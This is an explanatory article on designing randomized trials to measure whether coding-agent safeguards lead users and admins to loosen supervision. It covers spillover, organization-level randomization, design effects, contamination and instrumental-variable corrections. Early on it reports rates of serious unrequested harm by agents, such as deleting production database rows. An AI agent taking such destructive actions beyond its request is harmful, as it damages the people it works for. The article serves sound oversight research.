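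Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover May and June 2026 and include only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

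Spillover could have raised the rate of serious harm under manual approval. If auto mode users shared broad allow rules, as Ana did, their colleagues' manual sessions would run more commands without a prompt. Suppose this happened in a quarter of manual sessions and doubled the rate in those sessions. Without spillover, the manual rate would then be 6.3% / 1.25, or about 5%, which is still twice the rate in auto mode. Spillover could also have made manual sessions safer. Zhou and other engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands in their settings, and if such rules spread, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

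Users' choice of mode for each task may matter more than either kind of spillover. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends something similar for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, the sessions that could do the most damage end up among the manual ones, which makes manual approval look worse than it is.

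Anthropic also doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often, they would contain more serious harm per session overall, despite the lower percentage. The results also aren't broken down by organization or by how many colleagues used auto mode, so readers can't tell how much spillover there was. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, and it is in the same direction as in the tester study, where colleagues' settings played no part.

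### Recording where each setting came from

To tell whether a user copied a setting or changed their mind, an analyst needs to know which setting each user had, when it took effect, and where it came from. For Ben, a useful record would be "any Python command allowed since March 3, from the repository, committed by Ana (treatment group)".

The standard logs are too coarse to show exactly where a permission decision came from. Claude Code uses the label "config" for several sources, and *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists only two sources for a decision in OpenAI's Codex, config and user.

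According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, recent versions of Claude Code also record which admin sources supplied a session's policy, both when the session starts and if the policy changes during it. Admins can add a fingerprint of the policy to this record, which would show when a whole company moved to the same policy. The record can include the managed default mode, but it hides the content of permission rules, so an admin's rule for `npm test` looks the same as one for any Python command. A separate event records what triggered a change of mode, such as the developer's keystroke. The log already distinguishes plugins a user installed from those an admin supplied.

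Developers' and repositories' settings take more work to track. Anthropic's guide to hooks shows how to use one to log each change to a settings file, with the time and whether the file belongs to the user, the repository or the admin. The hook runs only during a session, so it would miss a rule that Ben downloaded overnight. Saving a copy of the settings whenever a session starts would catch it, and the repository's history shows who added the rule. These records go to the customer's systems, so a vendor would need its customers' cooperation or its own logging.

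### Choices to make before the trial

The analyst should decide in advance what counts as exposure. For example, Ben might count as exposed from the first session in which a treated teammate's setting applies to him. Otherwise, the analyst could easily try several rules and keep the one that gives the expected answer. The list of teammates should also date from before the trial, because the safeguard may change who works with whom. Murphy-Hill and colleagues identified review partners from reviews before the rollout.

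Analysts should record an admin's policy change as an outcome, along with its date and whether it loosened or tightened the policy. Suppose 30 of 100 organizations with treated users loosen their policies within 20 weeks, compared with 10 of 100 similar organizations with no treated users. The safeguard probably caused the extra 20 changes. Adjusting for each organization's current policy, as if it were a fixed trait like size, would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

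This comparison requires some organizations where nobody has the safeguard, preferably chosen at random by the vendor. They also make it possible to separate spillover from trend at week 20. If the unsupervised share there is still 20%, the control users' extra 12 points in the mixed firm are all spillover. If it has risen to 25%, 5 of the 12 points are trend and 7 are spillover.

If an organization's admin imposes the permissive setting on everyone during the experiment, the analyst should keep its users in the groups the vendor originally assigned and continue to record their outcomes, even though treated and control users there no longer differ. Dropping an organization is reasonable if its policy predated the experiment, but a later mandate may be a result of the treatment. Suppose the setting adds 27 points to unsupervised use in 40 organizations and 7 points in the other 60, for an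 average of 15. If the first 40 mandate the setting because they are so pleased with the results, dropping them leaves an estimate of 7.

Ending the whole study on one date is safer than dropping organizations one at a time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before Microsoft began to withdraw Claude Code licences, because engineers the company was moving to Copilot CLI would have looked like voluntary adopters. The drawback is that the study covers only the period before the withdrawal.

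## Randomizing whole organizations

In a user-level experiment, treated and control users are colleagues, so spillover reaches both groups. A vendor can avoid this with cluster randomization, which assigns whole organizations so that either everyone in a company gets the safeguard or nobody does. This design can measure the effect of a full rollout, but it usually needs many more users than a user-level experiment to reach the same precision.

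### Why the comparison now gives 15

In the earlier example of an invented check, users run 20 + 6Z + 9P percent of their sessions unsupervised. Everyone in a treated organization has the check, so Z and P are both 1 and the average is 35%. In a control organization, both are 0 and the average is 20%. The difference of 15 points is the full-rollout effect, whereas the user-level experiment measured an effect of 6 points.

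The estimated offset share also matches its true value of 75%, because the two groups now have the harm rates of full rollout and no rollout. The harm that the check would let through under the old habits, the third number, is measured by running the check silently on control sessions.

The vendor doesn't need to know who copies whom. Imai, King and Nall (2009) explain in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* that no assumption about interference inside a cluster is needed, because the interference is part of the outcome. If an admin loosens a policy after seeing good results, the effect of that change also belongs in the treated average, since admins would do the same at full rollout.

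The design assumes that users in one organization don't affect users in another, which could be false if, for example, a contractor works for both. It also can't split the 15 points into the 6 from a user's own check and the 9 from teammates, because every user has the same assignment as their teammates.

### Choosing the unit

Smaller units give the vendor more of them to randomize, but they let more spillover escape.

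| Unit | Spillover it contains | Spillover that escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Imitation among close colleagues | Repositories and admin policies shared with other teams |
| Repository | Committed settings and instructions | Habits and personal settings that developers take to other repositories |
| Cluster of closely linked users in one firm | Most copying between people who work together | Policies that cover the whole firm |
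| Organization | All of the above | Links to other organizations |

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* gives two reasons not to randomize individual users: a change may affect their collaborators, or an admin may insist that everyone has the same experience. Both reasons apply to agent safeguards. For a vendor with many customers, the organization is usually the best unit to randomize.

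A vendor studying a single very large firm could use a method that Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) developed for social networks in *Graph Cluster Randomization*. The method compares what happens when everyone has a feature with what happens when nobody does. The vendor would draw a network linking people who often review each other's code, divide it into clusters with few links between them, and randomize the clusters. The analysis would include only people whose surroundings resemble one of these two situations, for example those whose linked colleagues are all in the same group as they are. It would weight each person by one divided by the probability of having such surroundings.

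Suppose Ana has seven linked colleagues. If the vendor flips a coin for each person, the chance that all eight get the check is 1 in 256. If it flips a coin for each cluster, the chance is 1 in 2 when all eight are in one cluster and 1 in 8 when they are spread over three. In the three-cluster case, Ana's outcome gets a weight of 8 if all eight get the check. Large weights make the estimate noisy. Ugander and colleagues show that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of links per person if the vendor randomizes individuals, but only linearly with well-chosen clusters, provided that neighbourhoods in the network don't grow too fast.

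A looser rule keeps more people but adds bias. If the vendor accepts anyone with at least 75% of their linked colleagues in their own group, the estimate will be between 10.5 and 15 points. The added bias may be acceptable, as Ugander and colleagues point out, because the estimate becomes less noisy.

When an admin changes the policy for everyone in a firm, the change affects every cluster inside it. Randomizing clusters within a firm therefore works best when the admin agrees to leave the policy alone during the trial. The trial then measures copying between colleagues but not the organization's own response.

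### Setting up the trial

The vendor should finalize the list of organizations and their users before assigning anyone to a group. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work*, which calls organizations tenants, recommends checking for blank organization identifiers, users who belong to several organizations, and organizations with only one user. It also recommends an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product, to confirm that the groups are balanced and that each organization is in only one of them. At this stage, the vendor should also drop organizations whose admins had already fixed the value of the relevant setting.

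A random split of a few hundred organizations can easily put most of the heavy users in one group. Microsoft's SeedFinder tool tries hundreds of random splits, compares the groups using data from before the experiment, and keeps the split with the smallest differences.

The vendor then changes the default for the treated organizations, but users and admins may be able to change it back. Imai and colleagues faced a similar situation when they evaluated Seguro Popular, a national health insurance programme in Mexico. The treated areas received money to upgrade clinics and encourage families to enrol, but families elsewhere could travel to a treated area and join. The researchers compared areas by their assignment, regardless of who enrolled.

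If only 80% of users in treated organizations keep the check, the difference between the groups is 12 points, which is the effect of changing the default. Dividing by 0.8 gives the full-rollout effect of 15 points, but only because the example assumes the effect is proportional to the share of users who have the check. If people start copying each other only once nearly everyone has the check, the same division would underestimate the full-rollout effect.

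### The design effect

Colleagues resemble each other, so 100 users from one company provide less information than 100 users from different companies. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between organizations. If users' outcomes have variance σ² and an organization has *m* users, the variance of its average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

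If outcomes were uncorrelated between users in the same organization, the variance of an organization's mean would be σ²/m, where σ² is the variance between users and m is the number of users in the organization. A correlation of ρ multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. With 100 users per organization and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 50,000 users in 500 organizations give about the same precision as 8,400 users assigned individually. The standard error is about 2.4 times as large as it would be if all 50,000 were assigned individually.

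The vendor needs to recruit more organizations, because adding users in the same ones barely improves precision. At ρ = 0.05, an organization with 100 users provides as much information as about 17 independent users. Even with 1,000 users, it provides less than 20 independent users would, which is the limit for an organization of any size.

Randomizing organizations requires more users, but this is partly offset when spillover makes the full-rollout effect larger than the direct effect, because larger effects are easier to detect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the standard formula for the number of users needed. Suppose users' unsupervised shares have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. A user-level experiment then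 needs about 700 users per group to detect a direct effect of 6 points, while an organization-level experiment needs about 660 to detect a full-rollout effect of 15 points, even after multiplying by the design effect of 5.95. Those 660 users would come from only seven organizations, which is too few for the formula to be reliable, but the example shows that a large design effect doesn't necessarily make a trial impractical.

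Organizations of very different sizes raise the cost much further. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of organization size divided by the mean, and the design effect becomes approximately

1 + ((CV² + 1)m − 1)ρ

With a mean of 100 users per customer, ρ = 0.05 and a coefficient of variation (CV) in customer size of 2, the design effect is 25.95. A CV of 2 isn't extreme for a software company's customers. It would occur if 950 customers had 54 users each and 50 had 970 each, so that 5% of customers had nearly half the users. Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal sizes whenever the CV is above 0.23.

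The correlation ρ could also be well above 0.05 for supervision. If admins set and lock the permission mode, everyone in an organization behaves identically on that measure, so ρ is close to 1 and each organization provides only one useful observation. An estimate of ρ from old logs may also be too low if a safeguard prompts some admins to impose a setting, because that makes colleagues more alike.

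Measuring harm directly takes far more data because harms are rare. Detecting the difference between 3.6 and 3.4 harms per 10,000 sessions would take about 14 million sessions per group, even if every session were independent. Most vendors would probably have to measure supervision and task size instead, then use those to estimate the effect on harm.

### How Microsoft and LinkedIn recover some precision

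Microsoft found that the smallest detectable effect was at least 10 times as large in its organization-level tests as in its user-level tests. This implies a design effect of about 100 or more, which is much larger than 5.95, but a CV of 2 and a ρ of 0.2 would be enough to produce it.

Microsoft's main remedy is to adjust for each organization's behaviour before the experiment, a method known as CUPED. If a company's developers already ran 60% of their sessions unsupervised, a rate of 62% during the experiment is little evidence of the check's effect. CUPED subtracts the part of the outcome that earlier behaviour predicts. If organizations' averages before and during the experiment correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and a design effect of 5.95 falls to about 2.1. Microsoft suggests using one or two weeks of earlier data.

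The largest gains came from combining this adjustment with a cap on values above the 99th percentile. Sensitivity improved by 80% or more for most count-based measures and by as much as 97% for some user-level measures, but it remained below that of user-level tests. Dropping organizations with a single user improved sensitivity for some products and reduced it for others, where large organizations caused most of the variance.

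Limiting extreme values is reasonable for session counts but dangerous for measures of harm. If one organization responds to the check by giving its agents access to production systems and then loses a database, that loss may be the trial's most important result.

LinkedIn has gone further in making such experiments routine. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (Ba, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that randomizes customer contracts and measures outcomes for each seat, or user licence. A small business may have 2 to 10 seats and a multinational 10,000 or more. LinkedIn used to release changes to its enterprise products in quarterly batches without randomized tests. It now runs over 1,000 experiments per quarter on about 300 new features, and each experiment typically lasts two to four weeks.

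To calculate standard errors, both companies use the delta method, which treats an average per user as a ratio of two organization-level totals. Let *Yᵢ* be the total outcome in organization *i*, *Nᵢ* its number of active users, and *R* the group's overall outcome per user. The variance of *R* is approximately

Var(Yᵢ − R × Nᵢ) / (n × N̄²)

where *n* is the number of organizations in the group and N̄ their average size. The method measures how far each organization's total is from what its size would predict. Because it compares organizations instead of users, it doesn't assume that colleagues are independent.

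A per-user average can also mislead if the treatment changes who uses the product. Suppose an organization has 100 active users who run 20% of their sessions unsupervised. The check persuades 20 cautious colleagues to try the agent, and they run only 5% of their sessions unsupervised. The average falls to 17.5%, although none of the original users has become more careful. If the check instead drove cautious users away, the average would rise even if the remaining users behaved as before.

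Ba and colleagues test for this by comparing the number of active seats per contract between the groups, after adjusting for the number before the experiment. About 7% of LinkedIn's tests had a mismatch in sample sizes. The older check, which only counted contracts, detected none of these mismatches, because nearly every contract has at least one active seat. If experimenters can't find or fix the cause, Ba and colleagues recommend also analysing the total outcome and the number of seats separately. An experiment on offsetting could also report results for only the users who were active before it began.

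### Averaging over users or organizations

Small companies may respond to a safeguard differently from large ones, which have more locks and stricter reviews. If they do, the average effect depends on whether users or organizations are weighted equally.

*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with schools. Half of the schools have 40 students, who each gain 1 point from a treatment, and half have 10 students, who each lose 2. The average school loses 0.5 points, but the average student gains 0.4.

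Suppose the check raises unsupervised use by 20 points in the 950 small organizations among the 1,000 customers above, and by 5 points in the 50 large ones. The average organization's increase is about 19 points, and the average user's is about 13. If everyone runs the same number of sessions and harm rates are as in the earlier example, where each point cancels 5% of the benefit, the offset shares are 96% and 64%. A vendor concerned with total harm needs the user-weighted figure, or a session-weighted one if some users run far more sessions than others. The organization-weighted figure is better for estimating how a typical customer will respond.

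Analysts trying to increase precision can easily choose the wrong average. The weights that minimize variance give a large organization only slightly more influence than a small one, because extra colleagues add so little information. For these 1,000 customers, those weights reduce the design effect from about 26 to 6.6 and give an estimate of about 19 points. This is a precise estimate for the question about organizations, but it would overstate the total harm.

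Sampling the same number of users from every organization has a similar effect, because a simple comparison of the sampled users then weights organizations equally. Bugni and colleagues surveyed cluster experiments published in one economics journal from 2018 to 2022 and found that in most papers, the researchers didn't explicitly discuss which average they wanted to estimate. Up to a third of the papers used methods that don't necessarily recover either average.

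### A few organizations, or one giant

With few organizations, ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow. Rutterford and colleagues generally advise against small trials of this kind. If one is unavoidable, the calculation should use the t-distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples. They also mention a rule of thumb that adds one cluster to each group.

*Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) simulated trials with 12 clusters, the largest about 3.3 times the size of the smallest. The paper's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time with 250 clusters. LinkedIn's contracts differ in size by a factor of thousands, so intervals from a trial with 12 contracts could contain the true value considerably less often.

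A permutation test avoids this approximation by comparing the actual result to every result the random assignment could have produced if the check had no effect. But a very small trial has few possible assignments. If the vendor treats three of six organizations, there are only 20, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.1. If the vendor treats six of twelve, there are 924 possible assignments.

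One very large customer can distort the comparison even when there are hundreds of others. If it has 20% of all users and the rest are split evenly between the two groups, it makes up a third of its own group, so anything unusual about it looks like an effect of the check. Bugni and colleagues assume in their results that each customer's share of users becomes negligible as the number of organizations grows. The vendor could leave the large customer out of the main comparison and study it separately, perhaps by randomizing clusters of linked users inside it. The main result would then not apply to that customer.

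### The dispute over matched pairs

A vendor could also pair similar organizations and randomly choose one from each pair for treatment. Imai and colleagues argue that researchers should pair "whenever feasible", and that not pairing is like throwing away a considerable part of the data. In Mexico, they paired areas by demographics, poverty, education and health infrastructure. According to Rutterford and colleagues, if the outcomes of paired clusters have a correlation of 0.5, an unpaired trial needs twice as many clusters for the same precision.

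Earlier statisticians had warned that pairing could reduce a small trial's chance of detecting an effect. Imai and colleagues reply that this warning relied on a calculation that assumed clusters of equal size, which left out one of the main benefits of pairing. Using real data with unequal clusters, they found large gains from pairing with as few as three pairs. In their response to commentators, *Rejoinder* (Imai, King and Nall, 2009), they report that only 19% of 106 recent cluster experiments had used pairs. The commentators largely accepted the case for pairing and argued mostly about whether to add statistical models to the analysis.

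Microsoft tried pairing and recommends against it. Pairing gave no better balance or sensitivity than ordinary random assignment, and Microsoft lost more than half of the data in the tests it analysed. Organizations that started using the product during the experiment had no history to match on, so they were never assigned. If one organization in a pair didn't use the product during the experiment, Microsoft had to drop the other as well.

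Much of this loss comes from how the data are analyzed, not from pairing itself. Rutterford and colleagues note that analysts can ignore the pairs and keep every cluster, which works well in trials with a small number of relatively large clusters. A vendor can also assign new customers in a separate lottery. An organization that stops using the agent still has a known total of zero harms, and dropping it from the analysis could hide an effect if the safeguard led it to stop.

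The two sides also had different kinds of clusters. Software customers can leave halfway through a study, unlike health areas in Mexico. In the example with 1,000 customers, the vendor could pair the 50 large ones, which have nearly half of the users and probably a long history of use. The 950 small ones would balance fairly well by chance, and adjusting for earlier behaviour could remove much of the remaining noise.

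### Whether a vendor can run such a trial

Microsoft advises companies to run organization-level tests only when necessary, because they are less sensitive than user-level tests. That is sensible for a change that affects each user separately. If users influence each other, the user-level test is biased, and the comparison should account for that bias as well as for precision. Suppose that in the running example the user-level test has a standard error of 0.5 points and the organization-level test has one of 5 points. The organization-level estimate would typically miss the full-rollout effect by about 5 points. The user-level estimate would miss it by about 9 points, almost entirely because of bias, which adding users doesn't reduce.

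LinkedIn's 1,000 experiments per quarter also show that a vendor can run these tests routinely. Ba and colleagues say the platform overturned the belief that randomized tests were impossible for enterprise products. But its results mostly concern features such as a notification centre, and customers may object more to a random change in what their agents can do without approval.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, are more pessimistic. They studied GitHub Copilot in 5,414 multinational firms and consider experiments that randomize access to AI across firms "generally infeasible". Large firms adopt software through a procurement process involving legal, security and purchasing staff, so a researcher can't simply assign a product to them.

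That objection is much weaker when a vendor changes a default in a product its customers already have. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for whole plans without each customer having to buy anything new. Some vendors also have the necessary records. Chatterji and colleagues had weekly data on each ChatGPT Enterprise organization, including weeks with no use, and one of their samples contained 1,764 organizations.

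A vendor still needs to give admins notice and let them refuse. If many refuse, the trial measures the effect of offering the default and is less likely to detect that effect. A vendor may also hesitate to withhold a safeguard that seems to work, but it can roll the safeguard out in random order so that everyone eventually gets it. Seguro Popular used the same approach because budgets and clinic upgrades already required the programme to expand in stages.

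Where randomization is impossible, Raymond and Dillon offer an alternative. They used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub, which were scheduled before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. A vendor could study safeguards in the same way if reviews also prompt firms to adopt new agent settings. But if only 20% of firms change their settings because of the review, the estimated effect on those firms has a standard error five times that of the simple difference in outcomes between reviewed and waiting firms.

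Searches of one large preprint server found no trial that randomized agent permissions by organization, though a vendor may have run one without publishing it there. The closest trial, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. Treated workers supervised an AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle, while control workers handled every chat themselves. Alibaba assigned workers to the groups individually, so workers in one group could influence those in the other. The Copilot experiment by Dillon and colleagues had both treated and control workers in each firm, so it can't compare treated firms to untreated ones.

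*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomized whole courses instead of individual students, for ethical and instructional reasons. When a professor contributed two classes in the same term, one went to each group. This keeps differences between professors from distorting the comparison, but a professor could carry ideas from one class to the other. A vendor would have the same problem if it put two organizations with the same admin in different groups.

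A trial on offsetting would also need to run longer than most product tests, because settings can take months to spread through a firm. A trial of two to four weeks, the usual length at LinkedIn, would capture users' early reactions but would probably end before most admins had decided whether to change their policies.

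## Contamination that crosses organizational boundaries

Randomizing whole organizations keeps colleagues in the same group, but organizations share contractors, copy each other's public code and read the same announcements. If control organizations pick up the safeguard, or the habits that come with it, the trial can understate the effect of a full rollout. A longer trial gives admins time to react but also allows more time for settings to spread between organizations.

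### Routes between organizations

| Route | Example | What reaches the control organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared people | A contractor uses one laptop for a treated client and a control client | Personal settings and habits |
| Personal accounts | An employee signs in at work with a personal account that has the check | The check itself, outside the employer's records |
| Public templates and repositories | A developer copies a settings file that a treated company published | Looser settings without the check |
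| Vendor announcements | An admin reads that the check works well | A request for the check, or more trust in agents generally |
| Contact between admins | Two admins compare policies at a conference | A policy written for users who have the check |

Public files are the only route with much data. The others are plausible, but how much they matter for coding agents is mostly guesswork. Microsoft does treat shared people as a practical problem and suggests considering whether to exclude their sessions.

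Medical trials have the same trouble when clinicians treat patients in both groups. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covered 234 articles on mental health trials and found that this was one of the two main causes of contamination, along with clinicians or participants in different groups talking to each other. Typically, about one in eight control participants received the treatment. Companies are probably better separated than the patients of one clinic, but a setting is much easier to pass on than a course of therapy.

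The effect of contamination on the estimated offset share depends heavily on what crosses the boundary. In the running example, treated organizations have 3.4 harms per 10,000 sessions and the true offset share is 75%. Suppose 30% of control users get both the check and the looser habits. Control organizations then average 3.54 harms per 10,000 sessions, of which 2.98 would get past a check that covered everyone. The estimate is (3.4 − 2.98) / (3.54 − 2.98), which is still 75% because the contamination shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

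If those 30% copy only the permissive settings, the estimate falls to 43%, the same as in week 8 of the earlier example of copying inside one firm. Public files are therefore an especially troublesome route, because a repository can include an allow rule but not a feature the vendor has switched off.

### Copied configuration files on GitHub

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) searched 10,008 public repositories for copied configuration files. After adjustment for forks, which are copies of whole repositories, 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository. Of all matching pairs, 75.5% crossed organizational boundaries.

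These figures are weaker evidence of copying between companies than they seem. The 10.1% refers to about 30,600 files, of which about 24,400 are workflows for GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks such as running tests. Only 6,145 files, from 846 repositories, configure AI agents, so most of the duplicates could be ordinary workflow files.

The 75.5% includes forks, and an "organization" here is whoever owns a repository, which could be one hobbyist. The 10,008 repositories have 9,357 different owners, so at least 99.5% of all possible pairs of repositories cross owners. The lower figure of 75.5% suggests that people copy files within an organization far more often than chance would predict, which would help experiments that randomize organizations. But counting pairs gives popular files disproportionate weight. A template shared by 400 repositories produces 79,800 pairs, and the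 study found 88,517 in total, so a handful of templates could have produced a high or a low percentage.

The study contains very little about permissions. Only 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%) declared any, and Madatha warns that the parser that looked for them is fragile. Six of its 37 matches were false. The study also skipped files under 100 bytes, which could exclude a settings file with a single allow rule. Most of the agent files are presumably instructions, not permission settings. The study did not cover private repositories or personal settings, where companies probably keep most of their permission rules.

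### How contamination dilutes the estimate

Suppose users average μ without the safeguard, and the safeguard adds τ. The treatment group then averages μ + τ. If a share *c* of control users gets the full effect, the control group averages μ + *c*τ, and the measured difference is

(μ + τ) − (μ + cτ) = (1 − c)τ

The number of users a trial needs is proportional to one divided by the square of the effect it has to detect. Contamination therefore multiplies that number by 1/(1 − *c*)². For a true effect of 15 points:

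| Control users who get the full effect | Measured difference (points) | Users needed, compared with no contamination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13.5 | 1.23 times |
| 30% | 10.5 | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 7.5 | 4 times |
| 59% | 6.2 | 5.95 times |

The organization-level trial that needed about 660 users per group would need about 1,350 with 30% contamination.

*Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to controls who get only part of the effect. *c* is then the share of controls affected times the fraction of the effect they get, so 60% of controls getting half the effect count the same as 30% getting all of it. The formula ignores the extra variation from mixing affected and unaffected users, but in this example 30% contamination would add only about 3% to the control group's variance.

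The measured difference is a lower bound on the true effect only if contamination pushes control users in the same direction as the treatment. That may not hold for safeguards. An admin at a control company who hears about an accident at a treated company might tighten the rules, which would lower the control average and make the measured difference larger than the true effect.

### The case for randomizing individuals anyway

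Torgerson argued in *Contamination in trials* (2001) that researchers are often too quick to randomize groups. Such cluster trials need larger samples, so randomizing individuals can require fewer participants, even after recruiting enough extra people to detect a difference that contamination has made smaller.

One of Torgerson's examples is a trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease. Randomizing individuals would have required 1,282 participants to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%. The researchers randomized groups instead and needed 2,000. If they had randomized those 2,000 people individually, they could have detected a difference of 7 points instead of 9, so the trial could have tolerated about 20% contamination.

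The two designs break even when 1/(1 − *c*)² equals the design effect, the factor by which randomizing groups inflates the variance. With a design effect of 5.95, that happens at

c = 1 − 1/√5.95 ≈ 59%

At 30% contamination, the individual trial needs 2.04 times as many users as it would with none, while the cluster trial needs 5.95 times as many. Hemming and colleagues give an example with the same design effect, where the trial must detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A cluster trial needs 9,330 people per group. An individual trial needs 1,568 without contamination and 6,272 if half of the controls are contaminated, which is still about a third fewer than the cluster trial. When organizations vary in size as much as the 1,000 customers in the earlier example, the design effect is about 26, and the contamination level at which both trials need the same number of users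 rises to about 80%.

The break-even formula also assumes that the cluster trial is free of contamination. If 10% of its controls get the full effect, the break-even point rises from 59% to 63%. In *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* (2007), Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues simulated various patterns of contamination and found that cluster trials could be at least as biased as individual trials. In most situations, the individual trials also had more statistical power.

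Torgerson also objects that cluster trials often recruit people after assigning their group, so different kinds of people join each side. In the counselling trial, nearly twice as many people joined the control side, and those who joined the counselling side smoked less to begin with. Finalizing the list of users before assignment largely avoids this problem, but it returns if admins can withdraw after learning their assignment.

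### Why a bigger sample doesn't settle it

The power argument is correct, but a larger sample doesn't undo dilution. With 30% contamination, a trial with a million users would give a very precise estimate of 10.5 points when the true effect is 15.

In a trial of offsetting, this dilution makes the safeguard look safer than it is, because the effect being measured is a loss of supervision. In a drug trial the same error is conservative, since it makes a good drug look weaker. Suppose a vendor decides to ship the check if it raises unsupervised use by less than 10 points. The true increase is 15 points, but with 40% contamination the trial shows 9, so the vendor ships the check.

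*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a close parallel in medicine. Non-inferiority trials test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. When patients don't stick to their assigned treatment, the new treatment often becomes more likely to pass. Hemming and colleagues limit their calculations to trials that try to show one treatment is better than another, so their reassuring results don't apply to a vendor that hopes to find no offsetting.

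The two designs may also measure different effects. In the running example, the user-level experiment measures a direct effect of 6 points, which would still be 6 if no control user ever got the check. The organization-level experiment measures 15 points because it also includes indirect effects. The gap is therefore not dilution, although 60% dilution would produce a gap of the same size. Dilution of 60% is almost exactly the break-even point, which explains why the two experiments needed nearly the same number of users (about 700 and 660 per group). *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (2023) advises against randomizing groups unless it is necessary, but accepts as a good reason an interest in the direct and indirect effects together, which a vendor planning a full rollout has.

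### Correcting for who actually had the check

If the vendor knows which users had the check, it can often undo the dilution. Suppose 90% of users in treated organizations have it, 30% in control organizations do too, and the two groups differ by 9 points. Because the assignment was random, about 30% of all users would have had the check in either group, and about 10% in neither. Assignment makes no difference to those users, so the whole 9 points must come from the remaining 60%. The average effect on them is

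9 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 9 / 0.6 = 15 points

This is an instrumental-variable estimate, like the one Dillon and colleagues used for control workers who obtained Copilot licences. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials*, point out that simply comparing everyone who had the check with everyone who didn't brings back selection bias. Control organizations that went looking for the check are probably unusual in other ways.

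In *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials*, Angrist and Hull (2023) reanalysed five trials that randomly invited people to bowel cancer screening. In a trial in Poland, Norway and Sweden, 42% of those invited attended, and the invitation reduced cancer cases by 0.19 percentage points over about ten years. In a British trial, 71% attended and the reduction was 0.37 points. After correcting for attendance, the estimated effects of screening itself were 0.44 and 0.52 points. Much of the disagreement between the trials came from differences in attendance.

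The correction needs two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, for example by getting the check only if their organization is in the control group. The second is that assignment affects a user's behaviour only by changing whether that user has the check. The result applies only to the 60% of users whose exposure depended on the assignment, so it excludes enthusiasts who would have found the check anyway. It is also less precise, because dividing by 0.6 makes the standard error two thirds larger.

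Researchers can apply the same method when people cross the boundaries of a cluster trial. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention* (2021) is the plan for a trial in Madagascar that randomizes the areas served by health facilities. Some women in control areas may use the programme, and some in treated areas may not. The researchers planned to report the uncorrected comparison as their main result and correct for these departures from assignment in a secondary analysis. A vendor would also do well to report both results.

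### When users without the check are affected too

The second assumption is doubtful for colleagues, because a permissive rule that Ana commits can change Ben's behaviour even if he doesn't have the check.

In the original example, colleagues' influence grows in proportion to how many of them have the check, and the correction still gives the right answer in an organization-level trial. Suppose instead that one colleague is enough. Having the check still adds 6 points to a user's unsupervised share, but the full 9 points of spillover arrive as soon as any colleague has it, perhaps because one committed rule applies to everyone. Full rollout still adds 15. If the users who have the check are spread across all of the organizations in their group, two trials could go like this:

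| Users with the check (treated, control) | Unsupervised, treated | Unsupervised, control | Difference (points) | Corrected estimate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 0% | 32.6% | 20% | 12.6 | 21 |
| 90%, 30% | 34.4% | 30.8% | 3.6 | 6 |

The gap in exposure is 60 percentage points in both trials, so both estimates divide by 0.6. When no control user has the check, the estimate is far too high, because everyone in the treated organizations gets the 9 points of spillover although only 60% of them have the check, and dividing by 0.6 inflates those 9 points to 15. When 30% of control users have the check, the estimate is far too low, because both groups get all of the spillover and it drops out of the comparison.

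Vazquez-Bare (2020), in *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, shows that overcounting is a general problem. With spillovers, the corrected estimate is usually a mixture of direct and spillover effects, with weights that add up to more than one. For pairs of people, Vazquez-Bare shows how to estimate the two effects separately if nobody in the control group can get the treatment. A vendor that can block the check for control users therefore has a good reason to do so.

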